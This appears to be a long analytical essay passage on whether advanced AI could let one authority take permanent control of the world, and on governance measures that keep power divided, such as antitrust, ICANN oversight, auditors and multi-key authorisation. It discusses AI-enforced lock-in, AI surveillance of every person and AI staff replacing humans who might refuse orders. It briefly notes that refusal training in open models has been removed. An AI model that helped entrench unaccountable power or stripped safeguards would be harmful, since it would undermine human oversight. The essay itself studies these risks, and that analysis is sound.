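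The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack has begun, because its submarines survive, but it has to act beforehand to stop a rival's AI. If it waits too long, it may lose the ability to act. The right moment is also hard to recognise, because a breakthrough in training methods would be much harder to see than a missile site, and each new data centre is only slightly more alarming than the last.

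States seem to sabotage weak rivals more readily than strong ones. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. But when only the United States had the bomb, it did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme, and both superpowers considered striking China's in the 1960s but decided against it. Sabotage may also only delay a programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, had destroyed around 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges by 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

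### Growing past everyone else

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that the leading country might become dominant without attacking or threatening anyone, or giving rivals an obvious moment to strike. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, they could build more AI and more robots, and the leader's economy might grow much larger than all the others combined.

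If a country produced a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, it would produce 90 per cent of the total after about 14 years and 99 per cent after about 25.

The assumption that other countries will keep growing at 3 per cent is doubtful. If they get the same technology a year later, they will grow by 30 per cent too, and each will stay about a year behind the leader. Once they have all started, the leader's share will stop rising unless it can deny them the technology, or unless the growth rate itself keeps rising, so that a one-year lead puts it further ahead each year. So far, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models despite the restrictions on chips, which is evidence against the leader being able to deny others the technology.

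A larger economy also doesn't necessarily give a country authority over others. In 1945 the United States produced roughly half of the world's industrial output and was the only country with atomic bombs. It had enormous influence, but it didn't establish a world state, and it lost its atomic monopoly four years later. A country with 99 per cent of output would be in a far stronger position. Even so, the others would be no poorer than before, and some would still have nuclear weapons.

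### Agreement after a catastrophe

States could also agree to create a single authority. Bostrom suggests that a disaster might persuade them to do so, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. A single authority could prevent arms races and solve other problems that separate states can't, so support for one might grow as those problems became more obvious.

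The years after 1945 were the best test of this idea. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports that Albert Einstein and other prominent figures called for an immediate world state to prevent an atomic war. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted them to give up the bombs first. The plan failed, and both countries kept developing their own weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at one point argued that world government was so urgent that the West should fight the Soviet Union to get it.

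The atomic bomb gave states both a strong reason to unite and a strong reason to distrust one another. Advanced AI could easily do the same. After an AI disaster, governments might want an inspector with access to every large data centre, but each would worry about what whoever controlled the inspector could do with that access. They might accept an agency with power over AI alone, but it wouldn't be a singleton unless its power extended to many other areas.

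The European Union is the most encouraging example of union by consent, since former enemies peacefully gave up some of their sovereignty. But its members kept control of their armies, and Britain left in 2020. The United Nations looks weaker than it did when Wendt cited its growing role in authorising wars. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 without asking the Security Council and vetoed the resolution that condemned the invasion. In *Untied Nations?*, Chesterman (2025) asks whether states still believe a global legal order anchored in the Council is desirable, or even possible. He sees President Trump's "America First" policy as part of a wider loss of faith in global institutions.

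Trust in institutions can return quickly after a disaster, as it did in 1945. But the UN Charter, signed that year, gave the strongest states a veto in the Security Council, so it did not bring them under a higher authority.

### Regulators who copy one another

The economist Robin Hanson has argued in essays since 2020 that officials and experts in different countries increasingly belong to one worldwide community. They read the same work, want each other's respect and fear being blamed for an unusual decision, so they adopt similar rules without any treaty. He gives medicine, nuclear power and the response to COVID-19 as examples. He worries that if this continued, humanity could have something close to a world government, even without a central institution, and few places where anyone could try a forbidden idea.

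If all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values or goals, the result would be a kind of singleton that Bostrom allows for. AI could speed up this convergence. Regulators in a hundred countries would probably get similar drafts if they asked the same two or three models to write their rules.

So far, countries' policies have converged only partly. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while China was building more than any other country. In 2021 British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the coronavirus, a study that regulators elsewhere had been unwilling to allow. A country that has been copying others' policies can also stop, and the others could punish the first to do so only by cutting off its trade.

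### Losing influence without a ruler

Most people could lose their power even if rival states and firms remained separate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains how competition could cause this without a coup or conspiracy.

A ruler who can replace soldiers and officials with AI has less to fear from their refusal. Kulveit and his colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole of society. They argue that companies and cultures also serve people partly because they need people, and that a threat to strike or emigrate loses its force once AI does the work. They compare this with countries where the government gets its money from oil and so has less reason to listen to its people.

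Competition makes it hard for any state or firm to stop handing decisions to AI. Two rival countries might have officers review every decision made by military AI. The reviews catch some errors but take time. If one country drops them, it can act faster, and the other will feel it has to do the same. Both then have armies that people no longer direct, and neither has gained an advantage. The same thing can happen with rival banks or newspapers, and each change adds to the pressure on other institutions. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend more on lobbying, and the laws it obtains may make workers even less necessary.

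Human ownership of the machines could support people for a long time. Shareholders could live on the profits, and voters could tax those profits and share out the money. Voters have the most leverage now, while governments still need them. But both arrangements depend on courts and officials respecting ownership and votes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that courts and governments are also under pressure to rely on AI, and that officials would have less and less to fear from people who had only their legal rights.

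This process is close to the opposite of the fourth premise, since it depends on several competitors. A single authority could halt the race by imposing the same rule on everyone, and Bostrom lists control over such harmful competition among the advantages of a singleton. The two countries with military AI could also agree to keep their officers in charge, if each could check that the other was doing so.

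## Whether a single authority could become permanent

The fifth premise is that a single authority could prevent every later challenge and so last indefinitely. Hitler's supposed thousand-year Reich fell after 12 years, and the Soviet Union fell after about 70. Anyone who defends the premise therefore has to explain why government by AI would last so much longer.

The most detailed attempt to answer whether a single authority could become permanent is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

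### How an institution could last a million years

The institution would begin by storing its goals in detail. Writing does this badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of genetic engineering. An AI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the institution's founders, and future officials could start it up and ask for its judgement. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, officials could consult copies of the founders.

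It would then have to keep this information intact. Computers store data as discrete numbers, so they can compare copies to find and replace a damaged one. If there were copies on every continent, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden and his colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of permanently wrecking human civilisation. At that rate, the chance of this happening within a million years would be 63 per cent. They expect the risk to be much lower for a society of machines, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power.

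Next, the institution would need staff who carry out its goals. Finnveden and colleagues describe replacing human officials with AI systems that are "aligned", meaning that they try to carry out those goals and fail only by accident. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment. But an institution without competitors would have an easier task than today's developers, because it could use slow and expensive methods and wouldn't need AI more capable than a person. It could test each system in many simulated situations, have other systems supervise it, and regularly reset it to an earlier state.

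Finally, it would suppress threats. If loyal AI systems far outnumbered people, the institution could assign one to watch each person. Renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. If the price fell by a factor of 100, the cost would be $7 trillion, which a much richer world could easily afford. Finnveden and his colleagues doubt that this much surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

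This last step assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. "AGI and Lock-in" doesn't argue that anyone will achieve this, so it gives no reason to think that the obstacles to the fourth premise, such as fast followers and nuclear-armed rivals, can be overcome. It also says more about what is feasible than about what is likely, and an institution that could make itself permanent might not want to.

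Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that an institution could store its goals and resist outsiders, but less confident that it could keep its AI staff loyal. They are most confident that an institution could last a million years on Earth, because it could do so by halting all progress. A permanent institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change its policies by voting, so it would not have to be a tyranny.

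### An error that every copy shares

An institution could reduce mistakes by asking several copies of an AI and following the majority. Suppose three copies inspect a shipment for forbidden weapons, and each makes a random mistake in one case in 100. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies make a mistake at once, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one case in 3,400. With 11 copies, the majority is wrong in about one case in 2.3 billion. If the institution inspected one shipment a day for a million years, it would have only about a 15 per cent chance of ever making a mistake.

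Suppose one shipment in 1,000 contains a new kind of microbe, and no copy recognises it as a weapon because they all learned from the same material. All 11 copies will approve it. Over a million years the institution will let through about 365,000 such shipments, and using a thousand copies would not reduce that number.

Finnveden and his colleagues accept that error correction depends on errors being independent. This is a fair assumption for faulty memory chips, but not for problems that affect many machines at once. They suggest giving the AI copies different backgrounds and presenting the evidence to them in different orders. This would make their mistakes less alike, but it might also make their values differ. If each part of an institution kept its own version of the goals, the versions could diverge until the parts came into conflict. An institution will therefore struggle to avoid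 both shared mistakes and internal disputes.

### What ended earlier regimes

"AGI and Lock-in" discusses four reasons why past governments didn't last: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technology, and rebellion.

Foreign armies ended both Nazi Germany and the Aztec empire. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI does not remove this source of instability. A world authority would have no foreign enemies, but only because the fourth premise already assumes there are none.

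The economist Bryan Caplan considers the death of leaders the main weakness of totalitarian states, which try to control every part of their citizens' lives. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he points out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died and that their successors then changed course. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards free markets. Caplan doesn't think economic failure forced these changes, since both regimes were very secure while they were starving millions.

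An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and his colleagues cite, suggests that death matters less. He found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. Both findings could be correct if most dictators fall to rivals well before old age and the few who eliminate all their rivals die in office. AI systems don't age, so a ruler could avoid the problem of succession by leaving power to them. That would preserve his goals, but he would stay in power himself only if medicine also kept him alive.

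New technology can favour new values. Farming led people to live in larger groups and accept more hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. AI would probably speed up such changes at first. Finnveden and his colleagues expect these changes to stop once people have invented every major technology, or earlier if one authority is so far ahead that no invention could help a weak group overtake it. Their main doubt is about hacking, because an attack that would damage only part of a divided world might disable a centralised one.

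Rebellion is the threat to a single authority that AI would reduce most. A coup needs soldiers and officials to join in or stand aside, so an authority that had replaced them with loyal AI would be safe from coups. A popular uprising could still happen, but it would have little chance against an authority with overwhelming force.

### A world with nothing outside it

Bostrom lists several things that could rescue a badly governed country. Other states may overtake it economically, or invade. Its people may emigrate. Foreign inventions may gradually reach it, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. Several of these affected East Germany. It lost about three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many of those who stayed watched West German television. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, thousands more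 left, and the regime collapsed within months.

People living under a bad singleton would have nowhere else to go and nobody else to copy. Caplan thinks the outside world was probably the main reason new leaders moderated totalitarian regimes. Senior officials were the people most likely to see foreign countries, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut off contact to prevent this, as North Korea has done, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually be too weak to resist them. A world government could stagnate without that danger. Caplan expects stagnation to make it more stable, because it is easier for officials to avoid all change than to work out which changes are dangerous.

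Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep different societies within it, so that people could still compare them and learn from the best. This would help only as long as the central authority allowed it. If a region embarrassed the authority by attracting too many people or too much admiration, it would still depend on the authority's goodwill.

### Drift, new cases and factions

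A singleton could change from within, even with no outside world to correct it. Error correction can keep a file of goals unchanged, but an AI that governs also has to learn about the world, and what it learns may change its goals. Human values seem hard to separate from habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AI values are similar, an AI could drift away from its original goals even if all its computers work perfectly.

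Drift is hard even to define in cases the founders did not foresee. Suppose they tell an AI to preserve democracy, and centuries later people can make digital copies of themselves. The institution must then decide whether each copy should have a vote. It could start up the original AI judge and ask, but the judge would need a long briefing on what had changed, and its answer might depend on what the briefing included and in what order. Finnveden and his colleagues would brief several judges differently and let them discuss the question. If the judges still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe but imperfect option. That is reasonable when a decision can wait, but here waiting would deny the copies a vote. If the copies outnumbered everyone else, denying them votes would affect who ruled as much as granting them.

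A very cautious institution could avoid such questions by banning philosophy and new technology, which may be the most reliable way to keep its goals unchanged. But the ban would leave the institution unable to solve any problem that existing technology couldn't handle, such as leaving Earth before the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

Robin Hanson raises a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill warns that immortal AI could allow one set of values to rule forever. Hanson replies that being immortal would not give an AI stable values or control of the world. Software degrades over time even though it doesn't age, and the values of cities, companies and nations often change greatly even though these institutions can outlive all their members.

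The comparison with companies works less well against "AGI and Lock-in", because a company can't reset its managers to the state they were in on their first day. A better objection is software rot, in which unchanged code stops working because the machines and other programs around it have changed. An authority would therefore have to preserve both its goals and much of the world in which they made sense.

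Hanson also criticises MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition while humanity thinks carefully about its values. Hanson fears that such institutions could cause the lock-in they are supposed to prevent.

Factions could also threaten the authority's permanence. A world authority would need departments and regional offices, whose staff would have different information and compete for resources. If the staff were copies of a human brain, each copy might care about its own happiness and come into conflict with the others. AI designed without personal interests might avoid this, but people would have to set up the institution first, and they would probably disagree about which goals to store. Until they handed over control to the AI, the authority would be as vulnerable to splits as any other coalition.

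### A risk that has to keep shrinking

An authority wouldn't need to solve all these problems at once. It might first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for several centuries.

Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing in its first century. If the risk stays the same, its chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, and it will almost certainly collapse in the long run. But if the risk halves every century, its chance of never collapsing is

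0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65.

An authority can therefore make serious mistakes early on and still become permanent, as long as it removes dangers faster than new ones appear. Past human governments give little reason to expect an authority to do this, but they could not copy, test and reset their officials. The fifth premise is uncertain mainly because it is unclear whether AI staff could keep reducing the risk for centuries.

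### A guess about lasting tyranny

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He also estimated how this chance would change under various conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No added condition | 5% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
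| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The 25 per cent figure is the most relevant to the fifth premise because it assumes that the world has already united. Together with the overall figure of 5 per cent, it implies that Caplan gave unification about a one in five chance, though he didn't state this himself.

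Caplan had little evidence for these numbers. He had no statistical model and only a few regimes to study, and he counted the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one case. He admitted that his answer involved guesswork. He gave numbers because he thought people could compare and revise them more easily than words such as "serious".

AI plays little part in his estimate. He worried more that brain scans and genetic screening might keep secret sceptics out of the leadership, and that longer lives might make successors unnecessary. He expected better surveillance to add little, because he saw such sceptics as the real threat to a regime. AI officials whose thoughts a ruler could inspect would address that threat directly, which is a reason to raise his estimate. However, he also thought it highly implausible that a country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate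 the rest of the world. The short gaps between today's AI developers are some evidence that he was right.

Caplan's figures also cover only totalitarian rule. A permanent world democracy would satisfy the fifth premise without counting towards them.

### Permanence without a single ruler

The methods that could preserve a singleton could also preserve a divided world. Three rival powers could each store their goals, copy them and use loyal AI to carry them out. They could also jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise that none of them trusted the others to keep. Finnveden and his colleagues also describe independent groups settling space in different directions until nobody can ever unite them. This would also be a permanent lock-in, but it would rule out a singleton.

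Holden Karnofsky also sees competition as the main reason to doubt lock-in. He has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, partly because it could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names such lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his case and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove many sources of change, including death, generational turnover, and natural disasters, but is less likely to stop societies from attacking one another.

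Karnofsky describes three ways this competition might still end. One developer could get far ahead and take control, the major powers could divide up territory and commit to not taking each other's, or territory could become much easier to defend than to attack. Only the first leads to a single authority. Guive Assadi similarly argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that world government, strong coordination between several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each stop competitive pressure.

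Karnofsky also relies on the argument that small chances of lock-in add up over time, but that argument applies as much to a lasting division as to a single ruler.

A lasting division could be just as oppressive. Caplan discusses George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three totalitarian states share the world and are constantly at war. None of their officials can see a richer or freer country abroad, and each government can use its foreign enemies to keep its supporters loyal. Caplan thinks that such states would be more stable than the totalitarian states of the twentieth century. The greater danger to their rulers would be a province that broke away, became freer and gave everyone else something to compare their own lives with.

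## How governance can keep power divided

Measures that help keep power over the Internet and AI divided either make it easier to leave a powerful provider or let an independent body refuse what the powerful want. They can also do harm, because a regulator strong enough to restrain every company is a new centre of power that somebody could capture.

### Standards that nobody has to use

Nottingham (2023), in *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?*, recalls that when he began work on RFC 9518, he hoped better standards could keep the Internet from centralising, because standards let customers change provider and still reach everybody. He gave up that hope because a standard has no effect if nobody implements it, and because centralisation that engineers remove from one place tends to reappear in another.

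Email is a federated service, which means that anyone may run a server and exchange messages with the others. But fighting spam has made running a server so laborious that many organisations pay a large provider instead, as Nottingham explains in the RFC. Spam filters also favour large providers. Suppose a provider with 5,000 customers and one with a billion stop accepting each other's messages. The small provider's customers can no longer email many of the people they know, while hardly any of the large one's customers notice. The small provider therefore has to satisfy the large one's filter, and has little recourse if its messages are blocked.

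The chat standard XMPP had a simpler weakness. It lets separate services connect but can't require them to. Google connected its chat service to others in 2006, but in 2013 it began moving its users to Hangouts, a new service that didn't connect to others.

Blockchains go further than federation by running a service on many computers whose owners needn't trust one another. But somebody still has to write and change the software. When the Ethereum network switched to a method that uses far less electricity, its developers had to coordinate the whole community. Nottingham accepts that most people thought this coordination benign, but still counts it as centralisation.

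Standards have taken power away from some intermediaries. The early web let network operators insert machines that could read and alter pages without either end knowing. Now that most connections use encryption, an intermediary needs an invitation from one end to see the content. (Cloudflare can still read much of what it carries, because website owners invite it in.)

Nottingham's most practical suggestion is to standardise the features that companies use to keep customers, such as lists of contacts, and let legislators make the standards compulsory. The European Union's Digital Markets Act obliges WhatsApp to connect with competing messaging services that ask, and in November 2025 Meta announced the first two, BirdyChat and Haiket. Both are tiny, and users have to switch the connection on. Still, the law got a dominant chat service to open up, which voluntary standards had failed to do.

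### Who can overrule ICANN

The list of top-level domains has to be the same everywhere, so adding providers can't make it less central. But people can change who oversees it. Nottingham recommends a body that represents everyone the system affects, though he warns that the interests it governs may capture that body.

The United States government gave up its oversight of ICANN on 1 October 2016, when its contract expired. ICANN now answers to an "Empowered Community" of five groups, which represent governments, the domain name industry and its customers, national domains, address registries and ordinary Internet users. Acting together, they can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and dismiss its board. The regional address registries and the engineers who write Internet standards can also end their agreements with ICANN and give the work it does for them to someone else.

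The 2016 transfer removed one government's veto without giving it to another. But nobody knows how well the community's new powers would work in a crisis, because it has never dismissed the board. ICANN is also still a Californian corporation. In April 2020 its board refused to let an investment firm, Ethos Capital, take over the registry for .org names, about two weeks after California's attorney general had urged it to refuse. Many charities were relieved, but a state official had put pressure on a decision about names that organisations use worldwide.

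Some governments have long wanted the United Nations to take over more of Internet governance. In December 2025, the General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of its policy on the information society. It kept the arrangement in which governments share the work with companies, engineers and civil society, and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The Forum is an annual meeting that discusses Internet policy but makes no decisions, so it cannot check anyone's power, but there is also nothing to gain by capturing it.

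### Google after losing in court

Competition law can force a dominant company to make room for rivals, as judges have tried to do with Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Fortune (2025) reports that he objected to Google paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine.

His September 2025 remedies did not break up Google, and they let it keep its Chrome browser. According to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*, they ban for six years exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant and its Gemini AI app. Google must also give competitors some of its data and "syndicate" its results, which means supplying results that competitors can show as their own. In a December 2025 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District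 of Columbia (2025) wrote that the remedies were meant to "pry open" the markets that Google had closed.

A Technical Committee of independent experts helps enforce all this. It takes complaints about Google and recommends how often Google must hand over data and how many results it must supply, but the judge decides. The two sides have fought over whether Google may see confidential information that other companies give the committee. A company that depends on Google for customers may well keep quiet if Google can read its complaint. The committee also needs enough time and money to resist pressure from Google. Tech Policy Press adds that Google reportedly haggled over the members' pay and suggested that they work part-time.

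Competitors had received little from the order by late 2026. In May, Mehta rejected Google's request to pause data-sharing and syndication during its appeal because both were "still months away" (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google may ask again once a competitor is about to get access (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026). At the end of October, the judge was worried about continuing delays in the preparations (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). Both sides have also appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), while Google denies that it broke the law.

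Search is changing faster than the Google case is moving. In November the committee advised that AI companies could receive Google's results too, and that it was feasible to block "grounding", in which a model bases its answers on them (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026)). If that restriction stays, AI companies will get the results but won't be able to use them for grounding, which is probably the use they want most.

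A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, also declined to break Google up. Google had illegally tied its online ad exchange to the software publishers use to sell ad space. The government wanted Google to sell the exchange, but Brinkema thought this "neither realistic nor needed", according to the National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. She banned the tie and made Google connect the exchange to rival tools. An outside monitor will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code.

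Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges left Google with the tools it uses against competitors. His organisation had filed briefs for the government, but he is right that a sale would last longer than the remedies ordered. Google would no longer control a business it had sold, whereas the monitor's work ends after six years. But Brinkema's remedies could help competitors sooner than a sale would if Google fought it through every appeal. The government's own expert thought that ending one of Google's pricing rules would cut its commission from 20 per cent to about 16.6 per cent.

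### Europe's gatekeepers

Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can designate large platforms as "gatekeepers" without a court first finding a monopoly. Each gatekeeper then has to connect with competitors, let customers take their data elsewhere and stop favouring its own products. The Commission has fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €890 million under the Act, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU's tech*.

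The Commission has not yet applied any of this to cloud computing, although customers find cloud providers particularly hard to leave. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be gatekeepers. Neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds, but the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites high switching costs and AI tools that keep new demand inside each company's own cloud. The Commission is also investigating whether the Act's duties, which legislators wrote with consumer platforms in mind, suit cloud computing.

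The decision was still pending on 30 November, when CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that officials expected it within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply. Microsoft objects that regulators are ignoring Google's growing cloud business. The complaint is fair if the aim is to stop customers from depending on a few American companies, since rules for two of them may send customers to the third.

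The Data Act, a less famous European law, may do more. From January 2027, it forbids cloud providers to charge customers for moving their data and applications to a competitor. This directly lowers the cost of leaving, and the rule applies without an official having to decide which providers are dominant. But customers must still pay to rewrite software, which is often the larger expense.

### Auditors inside AI companies

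Outsiders can test an AI model once it is released, but developers use their best models privately first, so overseers need access inside the company. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed this in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Under the plan, as the law firm Holland & Knight describes it in *AI Pacing Agreements*, independent evaluators such as the research organisation METR would have continuous access to a developer's systems and training, much as employees do. Anthropic committed to the idea immediately, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

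An embedded evaluator would probably notice a dangerous experiment or an illegal order much earlier than a regulator would, but it can't stop either one. It can warn the public or resign, if its contract allows, and a company that admitted it voluntarily can also remove it.

An auditor is also tempted to be lenient when the developer it audits chooses and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. A public body could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers.

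In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also said he would name the person to oversee it, and an overseer who owes the job to the president is badly placed to refuse a president who wants to misuse AI.

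Legislators can make such oversight compulsory. Illinois did this with SB 315, which centres on independent audits of the largest developers. The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, test them itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore block a model, at least within Europe. But it doesn't run the models, and developers can challenge its decisions in court, so this arrangement concentrates much less power than a European state AI developer would.

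Compulsory audits can favour large companies. If an audit costs $2 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 per cent of it, while one with $10 million spends 20 per cent. Laws that exempt small developers avoid this. Several competing auditors would also be safer than one, because problems that a single auditor tended to miss would be missed at every developer.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending checks and balances to AI itself. It treats some AI systems as a fourth holder of power, beside the people, the state and companies, and would divide oversight among many bodies at different levels, as a federal constitution does. Dividing oversight makes sense, but treating an AI system as a separate actor is riskier, because its owner could then blame it for decisions the owner made. The paper also acknowledges that its scheme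 presupposes a liberal democracy, which is a serious limit when the danger is a government that abandons liberal democracy.

### Public computers and published models

Governments can also give people an alternative to the large companies. Goldstein and Salib report that legal scholars who see AI as a natural monopoly would consider price regulation, publicly funded competitors or democratic control of developers. Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, because the prospect of some monopoly profit encourages companies to innovate. Their argument concerns prices and quality, and barely addresses the risk that a company charging fair prices can still cut off a newspaper.

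Public computing capacity is currently small. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 advanced chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of roughly 300 times as many at the end of 2025. Isambard could not train a leading model, but university researchers can use machines like it to check developers' claims without asking the developers for computing time. A much larger public system would need protection from the government that paid for it, because a minister who controlled access might turn away critics by claiming the system was full.

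Publishing a model's weights does more than any other measure to make it easier for users to leave the developer. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it after the developer raises the price, goes bankrupt or receives an order to cut the hospital off. The copy is valuable because fast followers keep published models only months behind the leading ones. The hospital still needs chips to run its copy, so open weights work best alongside a competitive market for computing.

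The security objection to publishing a model's weights is that criminals get a copy too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have repeatedly undone this in open models with a small amount of extra training. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious use and cancel an account. Once the weights are public, a developer can do neither, and can't recall them if somebody finds a new danger. Delaying publication helps when the risk comes from flaws that somebody can repair. Developers could publish a model only after defenders have had several months to repair their software using one of equal ability, as companies did with Claude Mythos Preview.

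### An order that needs several keys

Automation could let a ruler act without the soldiers and officials who might refuse. A state could restore some of the check their refusal provides by requiring several people to authorise its most dangerous uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, armed action against its own population or a change to which commands its military systems accept.

The Internet's domain name system has a working example of divided control. A cryptographic key protects the system's root against forgery, and nobody, including ICANN's chief executive, can use the key alone. Fourteen volunteers from around the world, seven for each of two sites in the United States, hold the means to unlock the equipment that stores it. At least three of a site's seven volunteers have to attend before anyone can use the key. The volunteers have no authority over what the root contains.

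The number of people who must agree matters more than the number who hold keys. Suppose five keyholders decide independently, and each would approve an unlawful order with a probability of 0.8. If all five must agree, the order goes ahead about 33 per cent of the time. If any three are enough, it goes ahead about 94 per cent of the time, so the rule provides almost no check. But requiring unanimity can also block lawful orders. If each keyholder independently has a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, an urgent lawful order fails about 23 per cent of the time. A sensible rule might require all five to agree before AI is used against the population, but allow any one of them to stop it.

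This assumes that the keyholders decide independently. If five officials hold the keys but a president can dismiss them, the president effectively controls all five keys. A legislature, a court and an opposition party would each have to appoint some of the keyholders. The software would also have to block any order that lacked the required keys.

### The case for more control

Many of these measures spread power, which some people think is dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would do it, and punishing them afterwards would not help.

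Bostrom concludes that a world which draws such a ball needs extremely effective policing to stop individuals, and effective global governance to stop states. To show how far this might go, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears cameras and microphones, and AI monitors them for forbidden activity. He doesn't recommend building it today, and he accepts that the same powers could establish or entrench a tyranny. But if he is right about the urn, humanity may not be able to safely keep power divided indefinitely.

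Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a "Multinational AGI Consortium", which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so, which would end the race between companies. But members would be unable to leave by design, and their votes would matter only as long as the consortium's staff and AI obeyed them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, 2024) considers a smaller version. It concludes that merging the Western projects would probably be a mistake, largely because it would remove the rivals that now limit one another.

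Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposite case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think that attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands will fail as training gets cheaper. Restriction also fails suddenly, because if only three companies have a dangerous model and one copy leaks, nobody else has practised defending against it. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, whoever has the technology. For example, they would strengthen the filters that protect email recipients, because a model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud.

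A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement between Bostrom and his critics. If each organisation with a dangerous model has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, the total yearly risk is about 0.5 per cent with five such organisations, 9.5 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000. On these numbers, the model shouldn't spread to more organisations.

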